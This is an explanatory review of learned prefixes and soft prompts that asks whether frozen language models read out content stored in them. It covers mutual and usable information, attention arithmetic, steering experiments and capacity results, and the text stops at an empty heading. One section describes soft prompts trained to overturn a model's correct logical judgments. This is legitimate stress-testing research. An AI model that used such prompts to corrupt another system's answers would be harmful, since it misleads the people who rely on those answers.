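# Do learned prefixes and soft prompts encode structured information that a language model reads out, and how can this be tested?

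## What is a learned prefix, and what does it mean for a model to read information from it?

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on vectors, which works even if an input vector doesn't correspond to a word. Researchers can therefore put their own vectors in front of the embedded text and train them until the model gives the answers they want. These vectors are called a learned prefix. Researchers usually freeze the model during this training, which means they keep its own weights fixed.

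Learned prefixes began as an efficient way to adapt one model to many tasks. Later work used them to give a model a graph, a picture or a document without spelling it out in words. This use assumes that the vectors contain the content and that the model reads it from them, but a good benchmark score does not establish either assumption.

A prefix affects the text after it through attention, the operation by which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) moves information between positions. At each layer, each position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well a position's query matches an earlier position's key determines how much of the earlier position's value it receives. A prefix supplies extra keys and values for later positions to use in this way.

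### Soft prompts, prefix-tuning and adapter tokens

The simplest learned prefix is the soft prompt, a small matrix of vectors added at the embedding layer, in front of the embedded text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained a separate soft prompt for each task on T5, a family of language models. A written prompt has to take its vectors from the model's fixed vocabulary, but training can move a soft prompt's vectors wherever they raise the probability of the correct answers. For the largest T5 model, a five-token prompt has 20,480 numbers, and the model's 11 billion weights stay fixed. Switching tasks requires replacing only those 20,480 numbers. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) points out that the vectors no longer have to be embeddings of natural-language words. One therefore cannot simply look up what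 a soft prompt means.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trains the prefix's keys and values directly at every layer, rather than adding embeddings at the input and letting the frozen model compute keys and values from them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains that the model never computes activations at the prefix positions, so those positions need no queries. The text can attend to the prefix, which itself attends to nothing. One of Li and Liang's tasks was to turn a table entry such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." A prefix for this table-to-text task has about 250,000 parameters. Li and Liang motivate the method by analogy with ordinary context. Putting "Barack" before a gap makes the model give "Obama" a much higher probability, so perhaps a trained context can similarly guide the model through a whole task.

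An adapter token comes from a trained network, which computes it afresh from one particular input. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, built a system that answers questions about graphs whose nodes and edges carry text, for example a scene graph that lists the objects in a photograph and the relations among them. A graph neural network updates each node's vector with the help of its neighbours' vectors. The system averages the node vectors into a single vector $h$, and a projector, a small trained network, maps $h$ into the embedding space of a frozen language model. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, write the projector as

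$$t = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the $W$ and $b$ are trained weights, and $t$ is the graph token. The averaging throws a good deal of responsibility onto the encoder. An average of raw node features would be identical for any two graphs on the same nodes, however different their edges, so the edges can reach the token only if the network has already mixed them into the node vectors. G-Retriever also writes the graph out in the prompt as a list of nodes and edges. GraphToken, an earlier design, passes the graph on through the pooled vector alone, a difference that *Query-Aware Learnable Graph Pooling Tokens as Prompt for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out.

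### What a constant prefix can be about

Soft prompts and adapter tokens both occupy the slot in front of the text. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) notes that a system like G-Retriever can be viewed as a soft prompt in which a graph encoder replaces the directly trained vectors. But a soft prompt, or a prefix in Li and Liang's style, stays the same for every input of its task. It can therefore hold information about the task, such as the possible labels or the form of a good answer, or about its training corpus, but not about the particular table or graph that follows it. An adapter token can hold information about an individual input, though it doesn't have to. If the trained network returns nearly the same vector for every graph, the token works as a soft prompt.

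How a vector was obtained does not determine whether it is a learned prefix. Li and Liang contrast their prefixes with earlier work by Subramani and colleagues, who optimised a separate vector for each sentence until a pretrained language model reproduced that sentence. Those vectors were trained directly, as soft prompts are, but each was specific to one sentence.

This distinction determines which tests are available. Most methods of finding content in vectors work by comparison. A probe, for instance, is a small predictor trained to extract a chosen property from a model's vectors. It learns from many pairs of vector and property, but a single soft prompt provides only one vector. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a single activation vector is a constant, so its mutual information with any property is zero, whatever the vector's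 values.

Testing a constant prefix therefore requires creating variation. Researchers can train many prefixes, one for each document or task, and compare them, or they can edit a single prefix and measure how the output changes. Adapter tokens already vary with the input. ExplaGraphs, one of the datasets that He and colleagues used, has 2,766 graphs and so yields 2,766 tokens. But it can be hard to tell whether two tokens differ because the underlying graphs differ or only because the questions do. Before encoding a large graph, G-Retriever retrieves the part that seems relevant to the question. As Di Francesco and colleagues note, this makes the token depend on the question, even though the question is not an input to the encoder.

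### Four claims about a four-node graph

A graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, and edges A–B, B–C and C–D. An encoder and a projector turn this graph into a token. The model receives the token followed by the question "Is A directly connected to C?" and answers no. This is correct, but a model that answered no to every question would also get it right. The claim that the token "encodes the graph" could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

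1. The vectors vary with the source. Add the edge A–C, keep the question as it was, and the token changes.
2. The information is recoverable. Given the tokens of many four-node graphs, a separate predictor learns to tell which graphs have the edge A–C, and it succeeds on graphs outside its training set.
3. The model reads the information out. With all weights fixed, put in the token of the graph that has the edge A–C, and the model's answer moves from no to yes.
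4. What the model reads out is structured. After the same exchange, the answers that depend on the new edge change and the rest stay put. A now has two neighbours instead of one, and the shortest route from A to D falls from three steps to two. B and D are still not directly connected, and the model should still say so.

Di Francesco and colleagues distinguish variation, content and use in much this way, and they warn that a token may contain information that the language model ignores. Structure needs a separate claim because a single number can satisfy the other three. Suppose the encoder has learned only how dense a graph is. The new edge raises the count from three of six possible edges to four, so the token varies. A predictor can use density to guess better than chance whether the edge A–C is present. A model that answers yes to connection questions whenever the graph is dense enough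 may well switch its answer on A and C, but it would then switch its answer on B and D too.

A prefix can have a structured layout without encoding the structure of a particular text. *Discourse-Aware Soft Prompting for Text Generation* (Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2021) divided texts into segments and, in the lower layers, let each segment attend only to its own part of the prefix, to imitate the way documents divide into sections. This improved output quality over ordinary prefix-tuning, but the prefix was the same for every article, so it could not have held the outline of the one being summarised.

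Recoverability and readout are easy to confuse, as a case from He and colleagues shows. They gave a frozen model a scene graph encoded as a trained soft prompt and asked what animal was in the bushes. The graph contained an elephant, but the model answered that it was a deer and cited nodes and edges that were not in the graph. He and colleagues suggest that a single embedding may not allow the model to recall the entire graph. That may be right, but the answer is just as compatible with the frozen model failing to read an elephant that a probe could have recovered from the token. We cannot tell from the wrong answer alone whether recoverability or readout failed. Mallory makes a corresponding distinction for representation in general in *Representation in LLMs*: a medium can vary along more dimensions than any operation on it is sensitive to, and dimensions can be added without adding operations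 that use them.

The ordering of the claims is uncertain at one point, because whether readout implies recoverability depends on which predictors are allowed. A model might read out information that a particular probe is too simple to find.

### Why presence is cheap and usability is not

The standard measure of how much a variable $X$ reveals about a variable $Y$ is Shannon's mutual information,

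$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. Four nodes allow six possible edges and hence 64 graphs. If all 64 are equally likely, a token that takes a different value for each graph carries six bits, which is enough to settle every question about edges; the question about A and C accounts for one of them. It makes no difference how the tokens differ. Draw 64 distinct vectors at random, assign one to each graph, and all six bits are there although nobody has trained anything. The same goes for any invertible map. Since one can undo it, it has lost nothing.

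*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a model such as BERT computes from a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. By this standard, saying that a token contains the graph is almost uninformative, because it can be false only if the encoder gives the same vector to different graphs.

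Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who does the predicting. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The left-hand quantity is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it receives $X$, and $\varnothing$ means that it receives nothing. V-information is how much access to $X$ reduces this lowest loss, measured in bits if the logarithm has base two. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the predictors be able to ignore $X$, which ensures that V-information is never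 negative.

Their example is encryption. A message and its encrypted form carry the same Shannon information about any label, because unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But ordinary text classifiers can use almost none of that information from the encrypted form.

The four-node graph gives an exact example. Suppose the token has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. The coordinate $u$ is +1 if the edge A–B exists and −1 if it does not. The coordinate $v$ is +1 if A–B and A–C are both present or both absent, and −1 otherwise. The product $uv$ is +1 exactly when A–C exists, so the token carries one full bit of Shannon information about A–C. Let $\mathcal{V}$ consist of logistic predictors that take a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$. Across the 64 graphs, neither coordinate correlates with A–C, and the best such predictor, in average log-loss, gives even odds every time. The V-information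 is therefore zero. Adding $uv$ as a third coordinate raises it to one bit, because these predictors can now use information that was already in the token.

Computation can create V-information, contrary to the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues count this as a merit of the measure, and it fits what people train networks to do. It also describes an adapter's job fairly well. An encoder and a projector cannot add Shannon information about the graph. They can only put the existing information into a form that the frozen model can use, and whether they succeed is an empirical question.

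*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends using the best probe available, without artificial limits on its power, if the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information. This advice is sound for testing whether the vectors determine the property at all. But the vectors in a prefix almost automatically do, and a stronger probe only confirms it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a reason to limit the probe's power, which is that vectors that encode a property in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

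The amount of V-information depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, which the definition leaves open. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case in which a language model is trained to write captions from a frozen image encoder's vectors. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but it is so powerful that good captions may be due more to the probe than to the vectors. An experimenter testing whether information is recoverable can choose any class of probes as $\mathcal{V}$, but when the question is whether a frozen model reads the information out, the relevant predictor is that model with its weights unchanged.

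A list containing only one frozen model does not fully meet the theory's assumptions, because that model cannot always ignore a bad token. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. Log-loss can also fall when the token carries no information about any graph. For example, a constant token that only makes the model more likely to give short yes-or-no answers would lower the loss compared with no token. If the prompt also describes the graph in words, the test should measure how much the token adds to that description. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends V-information to measure usable information beyond a baseline.

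### What representation requires

Philosophers of cognitive science have long faced a version of the same problem, which is to explain when an internal state represents something rather than merely varying with it. Correlation is not enough, because nearly everything correlates with something. The philosopher Nicholas Shea appeals to internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to serve some task. Harding turns conditions that many such accounts share into tests for language models. Under these tests, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

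Her framework divides a system at the activations into an upstream part that produces them and a downstream part that processes them. With adapter tokens, the architecture already has this division, since an encoder and projector produce the tokens and a frozen language model processes them. A constant prefix has no upstream part at run time, so only the training that produced it could play that role.

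The information condition requires a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training set. We can test this directly with graph tokens, but for constant prefixes we need a collection of them, because each prefix stays the same whatever the model's input.

The use condition is much harder to meet. Harding requires an edit that makes the property less recoverable for every probe that might plausibly resemble the model's own way of decoding it, while leaving all other properties as recoverable as before. The edit must then make the output worse in the way one would expect from losing that property. In her example, a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If an edit removes grammatical number, the model should split its probability between "is" and "are". A shift from "is" to "was" would be a different kind of damage and wouldn't show that the model uses number. By the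 same reasoning, an edit that removes the edge A–C from a graph token should make the model uncertain whether A and C are connected, without changing its confidence about B and D. Harding grants that no experiment can check every probe and every other property, and she offers the condition as an ideal for experiments to approximate.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from exploiting it. The map carries information about the streets, and a person who navigates by it exploits that information. A person who used the map only to soak up spilled milk would not, even though the map would be useful. Similarly, removing a graph token that helps only as a generic soft prompt would hurt performance, even though the model does not use any information the token carries about the graph. Yetman also observes that the map carries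 information about which ink the printing factory had in stock, but does not represent it, because the ink has nothing to do with the traveller's behaviour. Probes can likewise recover many facts from a vector that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

Misrepresentation is the disputed condition. Harding includes it because representation should explain failures as well as successes. A token that misrepresents the edge A–C leads the model to a definite wrong answer, which correcting the token should fix, whereas a token that holds nothing about the edge leaves the model to guess. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why carrying information is not enough for misrepresentation. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so error has to be accounted for separately.

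Yetman leaves the condition out. His account requires that a state carry information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that success and failure depend on the procedure as much as on the representation. Someone who lines a map up with a compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, although the map is still a map. Similarly, a map that is right only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them. On this view, a frozen model that answered "no" whenever the token marked an edge and "yes" otherwise would still be reading the edge, although its accuracy score would not show this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about when a model has beliefs, also finds the condition redundant for its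 purposes.

Yetman's theory of representation may be the better one, but misrepresentation is still worth keeping for testing adapter tokens because it predicts a specific mistake. If the model is given the token of the wrong graph, it should make errors that fit that graph. A generic soft prompt would not produce this pattern.

The condition is harder to apply to constant prefixes. Yetman's account covers only representations that are supposed to describe the world, and excludes those, such as goals, that specify how the world should be. A prefix trained for a task resembles an instruction, which can be bad without being false. A prefix trained to stand in for a document, however, can be false, for example by getting a date or a name wrong. The test in that case is to change the document, train the prefix again, and check whether the model's answers change to match.

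## How does a prefix change what a frozen model does?

Each transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A prefix affects the text after it only through these heads, so the arithmetic of a single head shows what a prefix can add and what it cannot change.

### The effect on one attention head

A head gives position $i$ a score $s_{ij}$ for how well its query matches the key at position $j$. It exponentiates the scores, divides them by their total $Z_i$ to get attention weights $A_{ij}$, and outputs the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights:

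$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_r e^{s_{ir}},\qquad t_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j.$$

Now add a prefix with one key and one value, $v_0$, and let $s_{i0}$ be the score between position $i$'s query and the new key. The total rises to $Z_i+e^{s_{i0}}$. The prefix receives the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{Z_i+e^{s_{i0}}},$$

and every weight on the text falls from $A_{ij}$ to $(1-\alpha_i)A_{ij}$. The new output is therefore

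$$t_i'=\alpha_i v_0+(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i,$$

a weighted average of the prefix's value and the output that the head would have produced anyway.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive this result and its main consequence, that a prefix cannot change the ratio between any two content tokens' attention weights because it takes attention from all of them in the same proportion. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can change that, but retraining the weights that produce queries and keys could. The text affects $\alpha_i$, the strength of the prefix's contribution, but not $v_0$. Petrov and colleagues confirmed both points on the first layer of LLaMA, a family of language models.

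With several prefix vectors, the head adds up their values, each with its own weight:

$$t_i'=\sum_m \alpha_{im}v_m+\Big(1-\sum_m \alpha_{im}\Big)t_i.$$

The attention ratios among content tokens still don't change. But the prefix's contribution no longer has a fixed direction, because different queries can weight the prefix's values differently.

### One vector and two vectors

Suppose a prefix should store two facts about a four-node graph, that A–C is an edge and that B–D is not. A head outputs two numbers, and later layers treat a positive first number as evidence for "yes" and a negative one as evidence for "no". Without a prefix, the head outputs (0, 2) at the end of the question about A and C, and (0, −2) at the end of the question about B and D. The first number is zero both times, so the head provides no evidence for either answer.

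The one-vector prefix has the value (4, 0). For the question about A and C, its key has an exponentiated score of 3, and the text's exponentiated scores total 1. For the question about B and D, the key's score is 1 and the text's total is 3. The two-vector prefix has the values (4, 0) and (−4, 0). For each question, one of its keys has an exponentiated score of 8, the other has a score of 1, and the text's total is 1.

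| Prefix | Question | Weight on each prefix value | Weight on original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | A–C | 0.75 | 0.25 | (3, 0.5) |
| One vector | B–D | 0.25 | 0.75 | (1, −1.5) |
| Two vectors | A–C | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.1 | (2.8, 0.2) |
| Two vectors | B–D | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.1 | (−2.8, −0.2) |

With one vector, the head can only vary how much of that vector it adds. The first number is always $4\alpha_i$, which is positive for every question, so the prefix always pushes towards "yes", but by different amounts. A later layer with a threshold at 2 could still turn this difference in strength into two different answers.

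The two-vector prefix works like a small table, with keys as addresses and values as entries. If the second value is changed to (4, 0), the answer about B and D changes to "yes" while the answer about A and C stays "yes", which is how structured information should behave. A head can look up stored content only if its query selects among values in this way.

Having two vectors does not guarantee that the input can select between them. If both keys were identical, every query would split its attention evenly and the values 4 and −4 would cancel. Petrov and colleagues similarly report that, in practice, the distribution of attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input, so a long prefix behaved much like a single vector. They suspect this happens because each trained vector must both attract attention as a key and set the direction as a value, and these requirements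 conflict. That explanation fits their formulation, in which the model computes key and value from the same vector, but it is weaker when training sets the two separately.

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) set the prefix's keys and values separately and give an example in which selection is necessary. All the text's value vectors lie on one line, and tokens of two classes need outputs in two new directions. Two prefix values can point in those directions, while two keys route each token to the right value. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the model's weights, fails on this example because its correction acts on the text's own vectors. It can therefore add only as many new directions as the text has independent ones. A prefix can add as many new directions as it has vectors, up to the number of dimensions the text's vectors don't already span.

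### Later layers

The result about relative attention is exact only if the head's inputs are the same with and without the prefix. That holds in the first layer, where the inputs are the embeddings of the text. By the second layer, each position has already absorbed some of $v_0$. If we ignore the other components between the two layers, as Petrov and colleagues do, the second layer's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

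$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,v_0^\top Hv_0+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top Hv_0+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,v_0^\top Ht_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top Ht_j,$$

where $H$ combines the layer's query and key weights. The third term can make position $j$ more or less attractive because of what it contains, so the first layer's prefix does change relative attention in the second. But only the last term compares the contents of the two positions with each other, and it does so through the original $H$. Full fine-tuning can change $H$, and a prefix cannot.

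So a prefix can change what a deep model attends to, but only by using the comparisons the model already makes. This limits the kind of processing a prefix can add more than the content it can hold. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer for which a single soft-prompt vector holds a complete lookup table. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign an answer token to each input token. An ordinary one-token prompt can specify at most ten of these tables, but a single soft-prompt vector can specify any of them by storing one answer in each of its ten coordinates. Attention copies the vector to the input token's position, and later layers pick out the coordinate for that token.

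One vector is enough in that construction because the selection happens after attention, but the construction depends on hand-built weights. Petrov and colleagues argue that real models, which learn from token embeddings, don't read vectors this way. That seems plausible, but their evidence is indirect. If they are right, a vector that works as a table for the constructed model may be noise to another model.

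### Steering without stored content

The main alternative to the claim that a prefix encodes content is that it only selects a skill already in the model's weights. After "I didn't enjoy the movie", a pretrained model might continue the review, label its sentiment or translate it into French, because it has seen examples of all three in training. The prefix could determine which one it does by shifting the model's activations slightly in a fixed direction.

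Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-vector prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. They also trained a four-head model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model performed each about equally often. A prefix trained for any one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. Without a prefix, the activations at the last input position did not predict which task the model would perform, but with one, they formed a separate cluster for each task.

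Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% on sorting up and then adding one, a combination absent from training. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. The sorting failure alone would be weak evidence, since one vector in one layer has few trainable parameters. Stronger evidence comes from a four-layer model, where LoRA reached 92% on the counting task and a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

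A steering prefix still carries information. Choosing one of four equally likely tasks takes two bits, and a probe trained on many such prefixes could recover the choice. But the prefix contains nothing about how to sort, so we can't infer from good sorting that a prefix encodes a sorting procedure.

Petrov and colleagues say that they studied mostly toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models. Gupta and colleagues give a reason for caution in applying them there. They trained prefixes on worked reasoning examples for a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and reached 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which was better than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On the AIME mathematics competitions, accuracy stayed near the starting level of about 13%.

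This weakens any general claim that prefixes are a poor substitute for retraining, but it does not refute the steering explanation, because a model of that size may well have had the component skills already. However, one could say this about almost any success. Experimenters know which skills pretraining supplied in the toy models, but nobody has such a list for a large model, so the claim that a skill was already there can become impossible to refute with benchmark scores.

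Arbitrary facts are a better test because the model can't have learned them in pretraining. Examples include the edges of a new random graph or the figures in an unpublished report. If a prefix alone lets a model answer many questions about such facts correctly, the answers must have come from the prefix, as in work on trained caches that store documents. Steering remains a serious alternative explanation when the model could have produced the answers from what it already knew.

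### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, put the steering explanation into Bayesian terms. A model trained on sequences from many tasks learns to predict as if it were inferring which task it is facing. A prompt then works as evidence. In their coin-flip experiments the task $\tau$ is a coin's probability of heads, and after a prompt $s$ and some flips $x_{<n}$ the ideal prediction is

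$$P(x_n\mid s,x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid\tau)\,P(\tau\mid s,x_{<n})\,d\tau.$$

The prompt affects only the second factor, the probability of each task given the evidence. It changes how much weight the model gives to each coin but doesn't add a new kind of coin.

If all probabilities of heads are equally likely at the start, then after $n$ flips with $h$ heads the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose we want it to predict as if the coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of three tails produces the prediction 1/5, but a single head would then raise it to 2/6, or 33%. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also produces 20%, but another head raises it only to 20.8%, because the longer prompt leaves little uncertainty about the coin's bias. Genewein and colleagues show more generally that if the target is a single task that pretraining covered, a sufficiently long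 prompt of ordinary tokens can bring an ideal predictor close to the best possible performance.

Genewein and colleagues also prove a limit on what prompts can do. Suppose each target sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. The best predictor should start at 50% and move quickly towards 20% or 80% as it sees more flips. But if a predictor starts from a uniform distribution over coins, any sequence of flips leaves a distribution with a single peak. No prompt can therefore make it assign high probability to both coins while ruling out those in between, even though pretraining covered both. The steering explanation has a similar limit for tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, although Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a large model.

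These proofs concern an ideal predictor and ordinary tokens, so they don't cover soft prompts, which correspond to no sequence of flips. Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompts with ordinary token prefixes in small networks trained on coins of every bias. A soft prompt of six vectors reached optimal performance on the 20% coin, but none of the 64 possible six-flip sequences did. On the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved predictions but could not reach the optimum. This limit on soft prompts is an experimental finding and might not hold in other networks.

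They also found that soft prompts turned untrained transformers, with random weights, into good predictors. This is their hardest result to explain if prefixes only steer what a model has already learned. These networks had no learned skills or inference to steer, so whatever they came to reflect about the target coin must have entered through the prefix, the only part that was trained. This shows that a prefix can use whatever computations a network happens to perform. It falls well short of showing that a prefix can store structured content, because the target in these experiments was a simple distribution over coin flips.

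### A prompt that makes a model check its work

Researchers rarely have a list of the tasks a large model was pretrained on, but they can still study which outputs a prefix changes and by which route. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, did this for a prompt that imitates the effect of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their teacher was a 20-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the student was the same model before that training. They trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors for the student, using the teacher's correct solutions.

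The teacher, the student and the prompted student each answered 100 held-out questions twice, producing 600 solutions, or traces. Zhang and colleagues then ran all the models on the same traces and compared their next-token predictions with the teacher's at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. On the teacher's own traces, the prompt reduced the student's divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. The prompt made tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The prompted student tended to question a result where the unprompted student would have stated it and moved on.

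This looks like steering towards a habit, and the effect of prompt length is consistent with that. In a separate set of runs, two vectors recovered 51% of the teacher's gain in benchmark score and 32 vectors recovered 90%. Yet written instructions to check each result closed at most 2.1% of the gap, about as much as the soft prompt's random starting values did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the soft prompt has not learned a message that words could express. However, they tried only two checking instructions and a neutral one, none of them optimised, so a better instruction might close more of the gap. They also learned nothing useful from mapping each vector to its nearest word.

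They also tested how the soft prompt has its effect by hiding it from some of the tokens. The model kept 80% of the improvement when only the response tokens could attend to the prompt, 33% when only the input tokens could, and about 1% when none could. The prompt therefore works mainly while the model is writing, as each new token attends to it, and less by changing how the model reads the question. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the two effects must overlap.

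They also tested giving every response token the same average of what the tokens read from the prompt at layer 5. The share of the improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%. Different tokens were evidently getting something different from the prompt, which is the best evidence among these studies that a trained prompt in a large model does more than add a constant push. It doesn't quite establish that tokens select among values, because the averaging would also remove differences in how strongly each token reads the prompt, and a single prefix vector can produce those differences. Even selection need not involve stored facts. A prompt could supply a cue for "check this" after an intermediate result and a different cue elsewhere. The analysis also covers only one soft prompt and reports no confidence intervals.

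### Prefixes that overturn correct logical judgments

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained soft prompts to make models give wrong answers about syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The benchmark has 256 logical forms, each in four wordings, and exact rules determine the right answers. One set of prompts was trained to change correct answers of "valid" to "invalid". Another was trained to change "unsatisfiable", meaning that the statements cannot all be true together, to "satisfiable". Chen chose these directions because adding premises can never make a valid argument invalid or unsatisfiable statements satisfiable, so even if a prompt encoded an extra premise, that premise could not justify the new answer.

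On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the prompts reversed between 72% and 90% of the targeted answers on logical forms absent from training, including with new wordings and rephrased instructions. On Gemma 4 31B, validity prompts reversed 56% of answers with new wordings and 54% with rephrased instructions, while random vectors of the same size reversed fewer than 1%. Chen also searched for short phrases of ordinary text that would have the same effect. One of them, "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle.", reversed 8.7% of answers on the forms used to select it, but none of the selected phrases reversed any answer on the unseen test forms. The phrases were deliberately neutral, so the comparison shows that irrelevant text cannot replace the soft prompt, but it does not test whether a direct written instruction could.

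Transfer like this doesn't establish that the prompts encoded a logical operation, such as negating the verdict, because a bias toward one answer could have a similar effect. The low damage figures don't rule out such a bias. At most 1.8% of the other answers on Qwen3.6 became wrong, but all those answers were already "invalid" or "satisfiable", which the prompts favoured. A model that always answered "invalid" would reverse every targeted answer and damage nothing. Chen added a fixed bonus of 2 to the score of the favoured answer, without a prefix, and this reversed 75% of the unsatisfiable cases and 78% of the valid ones, also without damage.

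Other controls support the same conclusion. Chen randomised whether the letter A or B stood for "valid", which rules out a preference for one letter. A prompt trained on validity had little effect on satisfiability, and vice versa. At most about 12% of answers changed in the way a shared operation would predict. When the training objective penalised a blanket preference, by asking for "valid" on invalid arguments while most correct answers were "invalid", the reversal rate fell to 31–40% on Qwen3.6 and 18% on Gemma. Chen concludes that the dominant effect is a broad preference for one answer, which is a simple form of steering.

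The preference was uneven. On Gemma, simple formulas based on the unprompted scores predicted the prompted scores fairly well. On the Qwen models, they often predicted which answers would change but not by how much. This unevenness is not good evidence of stored content, because even a single fixed value has a different weight at every position, and later layers can amplify the differences. The test sets are small, with six targeted logical forms in each. But when Chen rotated the forms through four splits, the prompts beat random vectors in all 16 comparisons.

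## How much content can a prefix hold, and can the model retrieve it?

The best evidence that a prefix can hold content comes from experiments in which a frozen model has access to a text only through the prefix, yet can reproduce it or answer questions about it.

### Cramming a text into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate one-vector soft prompt for each text. They put a random vector in front of the text and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps, until a frozen model predicted each next token correctly. The model should then be able to generate the text from the vector alone.

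Their simplest measure of capacity is the longest text for which the model predicts more than 99% of tokens correctly. This flatters the vector, because a language model can guess many tokens from the words before them. They therefore also measured information gain,

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+mem}},$$

where $H$ is the total cross-entropy of the text in bits, a measure of how surprising the model finds it, first without the vector and then with it. This resembles the V-information available to one frozen model, calculated for a single text rather than averaged over many.

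| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Longest random word sequence (tokens) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The models may have seen the books in pretraining, but Llama-3.1-8B also reproduced 1,568 tokens of fan fiction published after its release. The longest sequences of random words that could be reproduced were about half as long, yet the information gain was nearly the same for the Llama models. A vector's capacity is therefore better described by total cross-entropy than by text length. A text fits if its total cross-entropy is below the model's limit, and random words reach that limit in fewer tokens because they are harder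 to predict.

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one. But the ratio of 1,568 to 1 is a ratio of vector counts, not of data sizes. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is more than the text itself takes up on disk. The information gain is about 7% of those bits.

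Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same text from different random starting points. These vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The model made errors when given points on the straight line between two vectors that each reproduced the text.

### Progressive cramming

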